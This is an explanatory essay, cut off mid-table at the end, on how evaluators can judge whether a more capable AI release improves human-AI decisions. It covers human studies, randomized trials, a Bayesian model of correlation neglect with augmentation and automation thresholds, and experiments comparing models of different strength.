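# When a better AI model changes human decisions, and when to pay for a human study to find out

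## The choice an evaluator faces when a new model appears

AI models now advise people who make the final decision, such as doctors choosing a treatment or programmers reviewing a code change. Developers often replace these models. Each new model comes with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that the model does by itself. These scores don't show what people will do with the model's advice. To find out, researchers run human studies, which compare how people do on tasks with and without a model, or with different models. These studies are slow, and a model may be out of date before the results appear.

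Suppose a hospital's clinicians use an AI assistant to help diagnose patients, and the supplier offers a new version that scores higher on a medical benchmark. The hospital tested the current version with its clinicians before adopting it. Now it can install the new version based on its score, keep the old one, or repeat the test. Repeating the test for every release would take up clinicians' time, and the results may usually be the same. But installing the new version without a test is risky, because the benchmark doesn't measure whether clinicians would ignore its better advice or get so used to it being right that they stop catching its mistakes.

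The hospital's choice depends on two questions. How capable must a model be before the decisions people make with it improve, get worse, or fall behind those the model would make alone? And which upgrades justify the expense of testing them with people, in a laboratory or at work?

A trial in Kenya had the same difficulty. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant in 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. The assistant ran on the May 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Expert reviewers judged that clinicians who had the assistant wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the patients of those clinicians did not do measurably better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers,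 suggested in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that better reasoning can change outcomes only a little for the many primary care patients whose conditions pass by themselves.

The journal accepted the paper in June 2026, more than a year after the model's release. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and call their result a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes the same problem for large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) in general. Clinical validation often assumes a fixed model and a single trial, while providers keep releasing new versions.

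### What there is to measure

Three quantities matter to the hospital. Human-alone performance is how well a person decides without AI, AI-alone performance is how well the model decides by itself, and assisted performance is how well the person decides with the model's help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases drawn from real patients, and graders marked the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The physicians averaged 75% with ordinary resources, such as reference sites and search engines. With a customized version of OpenAI's GPT-4, they averaged 82% if they wrote their own answer first and 85% if they saw the AI's answer first. The AI alone averaged 87%.

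Uplift is how much access to a model changes a person's performance, compared with a stated baseline. Here it was about 7 or 10 percentage points over ordinary resources. Uplift can also be negative, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the word a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, but they keep it because it is the established term in the field.

Uplift does not imply complementarity, in which the assisted person does better than both the person alone and the model alone. Everett and colleagues found clear uplift but no complementarity, which seems to be the common pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far individual results lie from their average. If scores follow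 a bell curve, this gain puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But the same combinations fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same three researchers, had already found this pattern, mostly with older kinds of AI. Results varied widely around the averages from one experiment to another, and AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the newer analysis, with only small human checks. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a measurement of the AI working alone, so most of these studies could measure uplift but could not show whether the person added anything to the model.

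Whether better advice leads to a better decision depends on reliance, which is how far a person follows the model's advice, right or wrong. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish over-reliance (following the model when it is wrong) from under-reliance (not following it when it is right). They also separate reliance from trust, which is an attitude and only one of the things that affect behaviour. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised its most serious alert, and rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts thought the clinician's response unjustified in 716. A new version whose advice was rated safe and appropriate in 950 cases instead of 918 might have helped these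 patients very little unless clinicians also followed more of the advice.

### Two meanings of "threshold"

A technology can improve for years with little effect and then suddenly matter a lot. *Gradually, then Suddenly* (2024), in the newsletter One Useful Thing, gives the example of digital cameras, which were a niche product until their resolution roughly matched that of a Polaroid and then dominated the market within a couple of years. For assisted decisions, a capability threshold is the level at which a model becomes good enough to change the best arrangement, for example from the person alone to the person with AI, or from the person with AI to the AI alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares these arrangements formally. In the related model of *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), weak AI makes decisions worse, moderate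 AI improves them, and strong enough AI does better alone.

Medicine may be close to the last of these changes for some tasks. In the study by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored slightly below the AI alone, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed clinical studies and found that clinicians with AI did not always beat AI alone in the studies that tested both. Emanuel and colleagues, writing in *JAMA* in August 2026, think AI alone will probably soon provide better care at five basic cognitive tasks than physicians or hybrids under a physician's control, according to the medical reference service epocrates. This forecast leaves out physical procedures.

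AI companies also use "threshold" for a level set in advance in a policy, at which someone must act. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose original 2023 version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised at the time to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified its threshold for AI research and development, which concerns AI doubling the rate of progress.

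A company can change a policy threshold by editing a document. But the level at which a hospital's doctors decide better with AI than without it depends on the doctors, the model and the work, so someone has to measure it. The hospital may still want its own policy threshold, such as starting a new human study after a ten-point rise on the benchmark. Such a rule is useful to the extent that it triggers studies near the levels where decisions change.

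### How a randomized trial works, and what it compares

In a randomized controlled trial (RCT), researchers randomly assign participants to conditions. If clinicians chose for themselves whether to use a new AI assistant, the most enthusiastic might adopt it first, and their better results could reflect their enthusiasm rather than the assistant. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them roughly similar in enthusiasm, skill and other characteristics, so a difference in results is probably due to the assistant.

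Agweyu and colleagues assigned each clinician to one condition, 52 with the assistant and 51 without, because a clinician who switched back and forth would have carried habits from one condition into the other. Researchers can also assign cases, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) does by randomly assigning which cases come with the AI's recommendation. The data can then be used to compare the person alone, the person with AI and the AI alone, even if that last AI is one that nobody in the study used. With such data, the hospital could score the new version by itself on old cases, but it would still not know how its clinicians would respond to the new advice.

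Everett and colleagues randomized only whether the AI or the physician went first. According to *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same trial, the human-alone score comes from the answers that physicians in the physician-first group wrote before they saw the AI's. Some of that group's gain could therefore come from having a second look at the case.

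Researchers usually express the uncertainty in a trial's estimate as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The Kenya trial estimated an odds ratio, which is the odds of treatment failure with the assistant divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The data are therefore compatible with odds of failure from 45% lower to 8% higher with the assistant. The direction of the effect is also uncertain because the raw percentages were slightly worse with the assistant, while the adjusted estimate was better. A large effect in either direction is unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues put the range at 13 fewer to 1 additional failure per 1,000 patients, and detecting a modest effect on rarer events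 such as hospitalization could take more than 100,000 patients.

The Kenyan trial compared AI with no AI, which is the right comparison for a clinic that has no assistant. It is also the usual comparison. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the researchers who ran them, and 15 were RCTs that compared access to a model with a control condition. The hospital, however, needs to compare the new model with the old one, because its clinicians will have an assistant either way.

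That comparison is harder to make, because two versions of an assistant will often differ less from each other than either differs from no assistant, and the number of participants a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the difference. A simple two-group trial needs about 112 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.53 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' sample had 110. If the new version's advantage over the old were a quarter of that 0.53, the hospital would need about 1,800 people.

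The workflow around a model can change too. In an earlier trial from 2024, with the same cases and scoring, an uncustomized GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores, although the AI alone did about as well as it did in Everett and colleagues' later trial. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in their trial to the new workflow, in which the AI presented its own analysis alongside the physician's and commented on both. This compares two separate trials, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. Still, a hospital with a disappointing assistant might get more from changing how clinicians use it than from upgrading the model.

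### The ladder of tests

Tests of a model range from cheap to expensive, and an RCT with clinicians is near the expensive end. The idea of such a range goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes three ways to test whether people can understand a model's explanations. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a measurable proxy, such as how few variables a model depends on. In human-grounded evaluation, people do simplified tasks; laypeople might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation. In application-grounded evaluation, the real users do the real task, such as doctors performing diagnoses. Each kind gives more relevant evidence than the one before but is also more expensive, since experiments with people need time, money and often ethical approval,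 and experts cost more than laypeople.

For a new version of an AI assistant, the ladder has four main rungs.

| Test | Who does the task | What it measures | Kind of evaluation in Doshi-Velez and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model by itself | AI-alone performance on set questions | Functionally grounded |
| Simulated user | The model, with a second AI model playing the person | How the advice holds up in a conversation | Functionally grounded |
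| Laboratory study | People, on set tasks under the researcher's control | Uplift and reliance on those tasks | Human-grounded, or application-grounded if experts do a version of their own task |
| Field evaluation | People, in real work with real consequences | Effects on decisions and outcomes at work | Application-grounded |

The trial by Everett and colleagues was a laboratory study in which each physician took part remotely for an hour and received $100 or $199. The Kenyan trial was a field evaluation that followed more than 9,000 patients.

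An organization can also take intermediate steps. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends shadow deployment for high-risk uses, in which the model runs alongside normal work and staff record its output without at first acting on it. The organization can then give the model to a limited group of users, with close monitoring and stopping rules set beforehand. Shadow deployment would show the hospital how the new version does on its own patients without putting them at risk. It cannot measure reliance, because nobody is using the model's advice.

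Much of the older evidence on AI-assisted decisions comes from laboratory studies of far weaker models. Lai and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers, many from conferences between 2018 and 2021. More of the studies used simple statistical models, such as logistic regression, than deep learning, and in some the researchers made up the AI's output. Researchers often chose tasks for which datasets were available, so many participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Experts seldom took part, even when the task required expertise. Lai and colleagues called for field studies and longer studies. A hospital can rely on this literature more for definitions and baselines than for effect sizes.

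Cheap tests are attractive as screens for deciding whether a more expensive test is needed. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a proxy measure is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. Otherwise, it is appropriate mainly when a method is still immature or an experiment with people would be unethical. The supplier's higher benchmark score is evidence of how well the hospital's clinicians would perform with the model only if someone has already checked, with clinicians, that the two rise together.

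## A formal model of when better AI helps, harms or replaces the human decision-maker

A model can score higher on a benchmark without helping its users, because it may have improved at things they already knew or they may misuse its output. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a February 2026 paper by Saurabh Amin of MIT and five colleagues, combines both reasons in one equation. The paper then derives the capability thresholds that separate the person alone, the person with AI and the AI alone.

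### What advice is worth, and what misusing it costs

Call the average cost of a decision's errors its loss, so a lower loss is better. Imagine an ideal user who knows everything the clinician knows, and also knows how reliable the clinician and the AI are and how their mistakes are related. The marginal value of the AI's information is how much the AI's advice would lower this ideal user's loss. A real clinician will use the advice less well, and the misuse penalty is the extra loss that results. The paper proves that

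fall in loss from giving the person the AI = marginal value of the AI's information − misuse penalty

The equation holds for squared error and several other common measures of loss, but not for a simple count of wrong answers. It assumes that clinicians working alone make the best possible use of what they know. AI assistance does harm when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

A benchmark measures neither of these terms. It shows what the AI's information is worth to someone with no other information, which can be much more or much less than what it is worth to a clinician. Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and the clinician and the AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The clinician and the AI each flag 70 of them and also 999 healthy patients, so a patient flagged by either has only a 6.5% chance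 of being ill. If that is too low to justify treatment, neither flag changes any decision by itself, and the AI alone is worthless. But if their mistakes are independent, both flag the same 49 sick patients and about 10 of the same healthy ones. A patient with two flags has an 83.1% chance of being ill, which may well justify treatment.

Conversely, an AI that reads the same X-ray the same way an expert does could be very useful to a novice and add almost nothing for the expert.

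### Precision and overlap

To get from the equation to thresholds, the paper assumes a simple kind of decision. Suppose the clinician has to estimate a number, such as how many days a patient will take to recover, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. The errors follow bell curves. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a source with small errors has high precision. The model uses three precisions:

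- τ0 is the precision of the prior, which is what anyone could say before examining the patient, for example from the average recovery time.
- τH is the precision of the clinician's own information.
- τA is the precision of the AI's information. A more capable release has a higher τA.

The precisions of independent sources add, so a clinician who combines the prior with their own information has a loss of 1/(τ0 + τH), and the AI alone has a loss of 1/(τ0 + τA).

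In the model, the clinician and the AI each build an estimate from many small pieces of evidence, or cues, such as a blood test or a pattern in past cases. They share some of these cues, so their errors are correlated. Information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the clinician already has. λ also equals the covariance of their errors divided by the variance of the clinician's errors, so an evaluator could estimate it without listing any cues. The number of shared cues can't exceed the number the clinician has, so τA can't exceed τH/λ.

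An ideal user would separate what is new in the AI's advice from what the clinician already knew. The new part has a precision of

(1 − λ)² / (1/τA − λ²/τH)

and adding this to τ0 + τH gives the ideal user's total precision. The ideal user never does worse than the clinician alone or the AI alone. In this model, then, AI assistance can do harm, or fall behind the AI alone, only because people misuse the advice.

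### Counting the same evidence twice

The misuse studied in the paper is correlation neglect, treating evidence from two sources as independent when they partly share it. If the clinician and the AI both rely on the same blood test, the AI's agreement can seem like an independent second opinion even though it rests partly on the same evidence. Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, calls an AI that only repeats what the user thinks "just an echo chamber" in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an MIT press release.

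A clinician with correlation neglect knows how precise each source is and weights it accordingly. Writing T for τ0 + τH + τA, the weights are τ0/T, τH/T and τA/T. A source with precision τ has an error variance of 1/τ, so giving it a weight of τ/T adds τ/T² to the expected squared error. The three sources together add T/T², or 1/T. This would be the whole loss if they really were independent. But the clinician's errors and the AI's also tend to go in the same direction, with a covariance of λ/τH, and this adds 2 × (τH/T) × (τA/T) × (λ/τH). The assisted clinician's loss is therefore

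1/T + 2λτA/T²

The second term grows with the overlap and disappears if there is none.

### The two thresholds

The assisted clinician does better than the clinician alone when 1/T + 2λτA/T² is less than 1/(τ0 + τH). This simplifies to a condition on the AI's precision, which has to exceed the augmentation threshold:

τaug = (2λ − 1)(τ0 + τH)

If the overlap is below one half, this number is negative and even a very weak AI helps. Above one half, the clinician already knows most of what the AI contributes, and a weak AI makes the clinician's decisions worse.

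The AI alone does better than the assisted clinician when 2λτA(τ0 + τA) is greater than τH × T. Solving for τA gives the automation threshold:

τauto = (τH − 2λτ0 + √((τH − 2λτ0)² + 8λτH(τ0 + τH))) / 4λ

More overlap raises the augmentation threshold and lowers the automation threshold, so the range in which the clinician and the AI do best together gets narrower. It vanishes when the overlap reaches

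λmax = 1/2 + τH / (2(τ0 + τH))

Above λmax, complementarity is impossible at any level of AI capability. The best arrangement switches directly from the clinician alone to the AI alone once the AI is more precise than the clinician. Around that point, the assisted clinician can do worse than either alone. For example, when all three precisions equal 1 and the overlap is 0.85, the loss is 0.5 for either the clinician or the AI alone and 0.522 for the clinician with the AI.

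If τ0 and τH are both 1, λmax is 0.75, and the best arrangement depends on the overlap and the AI's precision as follows.

| Overlap | Clinician alone is best | Clinician with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | τA below 1.55 | τA above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | τA below 0.68 | τA from 0.68 to 1.10 | τA above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | τA below 1 | Never | τA above 1 |

### Three releases and an upgrade

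Take the middle row, and suppose a supplier brings out releases with precisions of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2. Each falls in a different range.

| τA | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone | Ideal user with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.667 | 0.483 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.462 |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.470 | 0.455 | 0.438 |

If accuracy is all that matters, the hospital should withhold the 0.5 release, give clinicians the 0.9 release, and let the 1.2 release decide alone. Over the three releases, the marginal value of the AI's information rises from 0.017 to 0.038 and then 0.062. The misuse penalty rises more slowly, from 0.024 to 0.026 and then 0.032, so the AI starts to help with the 0.9 release. The penalty also explains why the 1.2 release does better without the clinician, since an ideal user would still beat it.

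Suppose the hospital has a release with a precision of 0.70 and the supplier offers one with 1.08. This upgrade doesn't cross a threshold, because the clinician with AI is the best arrangement before and after. But the assisted loss falls from 0.499 to 0.477, an improvement three times as large as the harm from the 0.5 release. An upgrade from 0.66 to 0.70 crosses the augmentation threshold but lowers the loss by only 0.002. Two arrangements are equally good at a threshold, so their losses differ little just on either side of it.

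The thresholds matter if the hospital might withdraw the assistant or let it decide alone. If clinicians will keep deciding with one version or the other, the hospital only needs to know whether the new version lowers the assisted loss. In this example, a better AI always lowers it once τA is above about 0.29. Below that, a better AI raises it, to a maximum of 0.511. The MIT press release says that performance suffers more if the AI is more capable, but in the model this is true only of weak AI.

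### How much weight people give the AI

The model assumes that clinicians know how precise each release is as soon as it arrives. In practice, they may go on treating a new version like the old one. If they weight an AI of precision τA as though its precision were w, the assisted loss becomes

(τ0 + τH + w²/τA + 2λw) / (τ0 + τH + w)²

Suppose the hospital replaces the 0.5 release with the 0.9 release, at the same overlap of 0.67. Clinicians who update their weights have a loss of 0.488, while those who keep the old weights have a loss of 0.472. Keeping the old weights helps here because it limits the double-counting. If the overlap were only 0.1, keeping them would hurt, with a loss of 0.380 instead of 0.366.

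*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a follow-up by the same team, builds this into a model of yes/no decisions. A trust factor, β, multiplies the weight of the AI's evidence. It is 1 for someone who takes the AI's evidence at face value and below 1 for someone who undertrusts it. If the person ignores the overlap entirely and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the thresholds are

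τaug = τH(β + 2λ − 2)/β

τauto = τH(2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / 4βλ

When β is 1, these formulas match those of the first paper with τ0 set to zero. An even prior contains no information, so λmax rises to 1 and complementarity is possible unless overlap is complete. If one answer is more likely beforehand, as with most diseases, complementarity again disappears before overlap is complete.

A person who undertrusts the AI is harder to harm, because AI assistance can do harm only if the overlap is above 1 − β/2, and this threshold rises as the person gives the AI less weight. But this person also gets less from a good AI, so the AI alone becomes the best choice sooner.

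The team reanalysed data from ChatBench to see which problem dominates in practice. In that experiment, crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The reanalysis covered 315 workers, who gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the ideal weight. The estimated overlap was 0.071 with GPT-4o and 0.127 with Llama. At that level of trust, AI assistance does harm only if the overlap is above 0.86. The model therefore predicts no harm, and accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with assistance.

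Undertrust lowered the automation threshold. With GPT-4o's overlap in the formula, the threshold works out to about 2.0 times the person's own capability at the estimated trust, and 7.9 times at full trust. GPT-4o alone got 88.4% right, against 85.1% for the people who used it. Llama alone got 78.7% right, about the same as the 79.5% for people with Llama.

Undertrust may explain only part of the low weight, because the workers lacked some of the information the team used. The team measured the AI's evidence on each question by how often the AI got that question right in up to 50 attempts, which the workers could not see. A simulated rule that combined the two measured signals with the right weights did 2.6 points better than the users of GPT-4o but 1.4 points worse than the users of Llama. The Llama users could read the model's reasoning and apparently rejected some of its bad answers.

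### Do people really double-count, and do they learn?

The evidence for correlation neglect is mixed. The ChatBench data rule out complete neglect, but they can't show how much of the overlap people noticed. In an earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues, a model in which radiologists neglect correlation and underweight the AI described their judgements better than eleven alternatives.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) got a different result. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives.) They showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21, before and after an AI gave its opinion. On average, participants who already thought someone was at least 62% likely to be over 21 didn't become more confident when the AI agreed, whereas a person who double-counts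 should become more confident whenever the AI agrees. Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident answer. Two other models fitted the average responses better than the one with correlation neglect, although fewer than half of the participants individually showed a clear point at which they stopped updating.

If this pattern is common, the formula for the assisted loss overstates the harm from agreement. It may also omit the harm done when a weak AI leads people to abandon correct answers they were confident in.

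The model also assumes that people never learn, which is clearly wrong about how much they rely on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

That change may mean only that the radiologists had come to trust the AI more, not that they had learned where its knowledge overlapped with their own. In the yes/no model, more trust without more awareness of the overlap raises both thresholds, so a weak AI becomes more dangerous and a strong one stays useful as an assistant for longer. Learning about the overlap would instead bring clinicians closer to the ideal user, who is never worse off with the AI. An evaluator who finds that reliance has changed since the last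 study therefore knows that the old thresholds may be wrong, but not whether assisted performance has improved or worsened.

### Does a new release have the same overlap?

The thresholds would be much easier to use if τA were the only quantity that changed between releases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an argument that this is roughly true. If a clinician already has 67% of the cues that an AI could get from its data sources, and a more capable AI picks up more of these cues at random, then about 67% of the AI's cues will overlap with the clinician's, however many the AI has. A new release would then change the AI's capability but leave this percentage about the same, because the overlap depends on the field of work.

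The paper names two exceptions. A model may gain a new kind of data, such as images or sensor readings, or clinicians may change what they pay attention to. A new kind of data can matter more than a large rise in capability. In the worked example, raising τA from 0.9 to 1.2 lowers the assisted loss from 0.488 to 0.470. Keeping τA at 0.9 but cutting the overlap from 0.67 to 0.4 lowers it to 0.430, although a benchmark would show no change.

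AI developers don't add knowledge to their models at random either. In the ChatBench data, the stronger model's knowledge overlapped less with people's, by a statistically clear 0.056. The two models came from different companies, so this is not a test of successive releases. Overlap also seemed to depend on the field, at about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make errors more similar to one another's. The best models may therefore all overlap with people to a similar degree, but the study compared models only with other models.

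The argument about accessible cues also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that automation is inevitable as AI improves. If the AI cannot access some of the clinician's cues, such as how the patient looks on entering the room, its precision has a lower ceiling of sτH/λ, where s is the share of the clinician's cues it can access. In the worked example, the AI reaches the automation threshold only if s is at least 74%. If s is 60%, its precision stops at 0.90, and the clinician with AI permanently remains the best arrangement.

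### Better estimates and better actions

Squared error falls with every small improvement in an estimate, but many real decisions stay the same, because a clinician either treats a patient or doesn't. If the clinician treats only patients whose estimated risk is above 50%, changing an estimate from 20% to 30% doesn't change the treatment.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that a person's knowledge adds value to an AI's decision only to the extent that it could change the best action. To test how much this matters, they paired each of five radiologists with each of five possible findings, using 500 chest X-rays. For each of the 25 pairs, they measured how much the radiologist's opinion improved the AI's prediction and how much value it added to the decision.

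With the same radiologists, X-rays and AI, the correlation between the two measures changed with the value placed on each kind of correct decision. It averaged 0.477 when both kinds were equally valuable, so that the AI should act above a probability of 50%. It was about zero (−0.051) when correctly finding a problem was worth five times as much as correctly ruling one out. When correctly ruling out a problem was worth five times as much as finding one, the AI should act only above 83%, and the radiologists' opinions had any estimated decision value in only 7 of the 25 pairings. The correlation in those seven was −0.112.

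The same applies to an AI's advice to a clinician. In the rare disease example, a single flag is informative but doesn't change the clinician's decision. The fall in loss from 0.499 to 0.477 could come with many better treatment decisions or none, depending on how many patients are close to the threshold at which the clinician would act. To find its thresholds, a hospital has to take into account how serious its own errors would be.

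### When nobody knows how the errors are related

The ideal user in the model knows exactly how the clinician's errors relate to the AI's. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study a person who lacks this knowledge but is otherwise unbiased. For each yes/no decision, the person and the AI each give a calibrated probability, meaning that the answer is yes in 60% of the cases to which that party gives a probability of 60%. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a decision. They call a rule reliable if, in every situation, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate party. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except possibly when the other is completely certain.

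A small example shows how a sensible rule can fail. Suppose the clinician and the AI assess 100 patients.

| Patients | Clinician's probability | AI's probability | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 30% | 12 |
| 12 | 30% | 60% | 12 |
| 48 | 60% | 60% | 24 |
| 28 | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Both are calibrated, and each alone would be right about 64 patients. They disagree about 24 patients, all of whom are ill. Averaging their probabilities gives each of these patients a 45% chance of illness, so the averaging rule classifies them all as healthy and gets only 52 patients right overall. Someone who knew that disagreement meant illness in this group would get 76 right.

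The theorem is consistent with the model of Amin's team, in which an ideal user always gains, because that user knows the overlap. That model suggests teaching clinicians not to double-count. The theorem implies that this may help but can't guarantee complementarity unless clinicians also know something about when each party is right given what the other says. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around this limit: independent errors, and data on how both parties' predictions relate to the truth. A new AI release can make those data out of date. The exception for certainty suggests a more modest way to collaborate, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

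Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study an intermediate case that resembles the arrival of a new release: the person can see how the AI's predictions compare with their own but doesn't know how accurate the AI is. A person who believes only that the AI is at least somewhat informative can be sure of gaining from it if the two parties' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI or a less accurate person. The result for negatively correlated errors also holds without assuming bell curves, as long as each party's prediction tends to rise with the truth. This makes the first model's assumption about the shape of the errors somewhat less worrying, although that model's exact thresholds still depend on the assumption.

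Byun and Wilder compared the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5 with those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.963 on questions about future events and 0.216 on the results of social science experiments. A rule designed to guarantee a gain did no better than the statistically corrected human forecasts on future events, but cut the squared error by about 3% on the experiments. Some of the 0.963 correlation may come from poor calibration shared by GPT-5 and the forecasters, since correcting the human forecasts alone reduced their squared error from 0.514 to 0.154. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts telling the AI to think differently from people, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

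### What an evaluator can measure

According to the follow-up paper, estimating all the quantities in the yes/no model requires four kinds of data on the same cases: the person's answer without AI, the AI's answer, the person's answer with AI, and the truth. The answers need to include probabilities or another measure of confidence. A hospital that kept its clinicians' unaided answers from an earlier study can run a new release on those cases and estimate τH, τA and λ without involving any clinicians. To predict how clinicians would use the new advice, the hospital has to either assume they would behave as they did with the old version or use another approach, such as the sufficient-statistic method, which doesn't need a model of how people combine evidence.

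The estimate of the overlap, λ, has to be accurate, because in the worked example a change of 0.01 in λ moves the augmentation threshold by 0.04. If the true overlap is 0.74 instead of 0.67, the threshold is 0.96 instead of 0.68, and the release with a precision of 0.9 does slight harm instead of helping. The ChatBench analysis, with 2,199 pairs of answers, gave a margin of error of about 0.04 for the difference in overlap between its two models. A hospital with a few hundred cases should expect less certain estimates.

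Overlap also differs between clinicians. A junior colleague with a random half of the senior clinician's cues would have a τH of 0.5 and a λ of 0.335. Any AI helps this colleague, but the AI alone does better than the colleague using it once its precision passes 0.94. A release with a precision of 0.5 reduces the junior's loss from 0.667 to 0.584 but raises the senior's from 0.500 to 0.507. A study that averaged their results would show a clear benefit.

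Evaluators can also measure the value of information without assuming cues or bell curves. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with both the person's recorded decisions and the AI's than with the AI's alone. This difference is the value of what the person knows and the AI doesn't. Swapping the person and the AI in the calculation gives the value of the AI to the person. The calculation can use whatever weight the hospital gives to each kind of error.

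Guo and colleagues used the method to find which clues people missed when judging whether videos were deepfakes. People working alone left more value unused in a flickering face than in any other clue, while the AI used it well. Seeing the AI's prediction helped people use this clue, but they still left much more of its value unused than the AI did. A hospital could use its existing records to look for similar gaps before a new release arrives.

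## Experiments that give people models of different strength

The formal model predicts where assisted decisions should start to improve or fall behind the AI, but only experiments can show where this actually happens. The most direct experiments randomly assign AI models of different strength to similar people and compare how well those people perform. These experiments are rare, and most have measured the speed and quality of finished work, such as a report or a translation, rather than the accuracy of a single decision.

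### Thirteen models for consultants, analysts and managers

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific. Each person did one task from their profession, such as evaluating vendor contracts, either without AI or with one of 13 language models assigned at random. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7, and participants earned $15, or $30 if they scored 5 or higher.

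Access to any of the models raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91, or 0.34 standard deviations. It also raised average pay per minute, before bonuses, by 81%, although the average time fell by only about 100 seconds from 1,600, a drop that could easily be chance. Basic pay was fixed, so a few very quick submissions can raise average pay per minute a lot. Some people with AI apparently finished very quickly, while many others saved little or no time.

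Merali's main result is that each year of model progress cut task time by 8% (95% confidence interval about 0.5% to 15%). The estimate includes people who had no AI, whom Merali treats as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Part of the 8% may therefore come from having any AI at all, which doesn't help someone choosing between two models.

A second estimate leaves out the people without AI and compares models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Tenfold more compute was associated with a 6.3% cut in task time, with an interval from a cut of about 16% to an increase of about 6%. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly progress to compute and the rest to better algorithms, but the compute estimate is so uncertain that the data are compatible with almost any split.

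AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks, but by only $0.34 on tasks that needed other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Yearly progress also seemed faster on analytical tasks, with time falling by 10.7% a year against 4.8%, but this difference mostly disappears when Merali adjusts for participants' backgrounds (10.5% against 9.6%). Participants had only a text chat with limited access to tools, so the results may not apply to current AI agents, which can operate the software themselves.

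### Better models, same finished work

Merali also graded what the models wrote by themselves for the analytical tasks. The weakest models did about as well as a person working alone, and the strongest did far better. But people who used the strongest models did no better than people who used the weakest.

| Models | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
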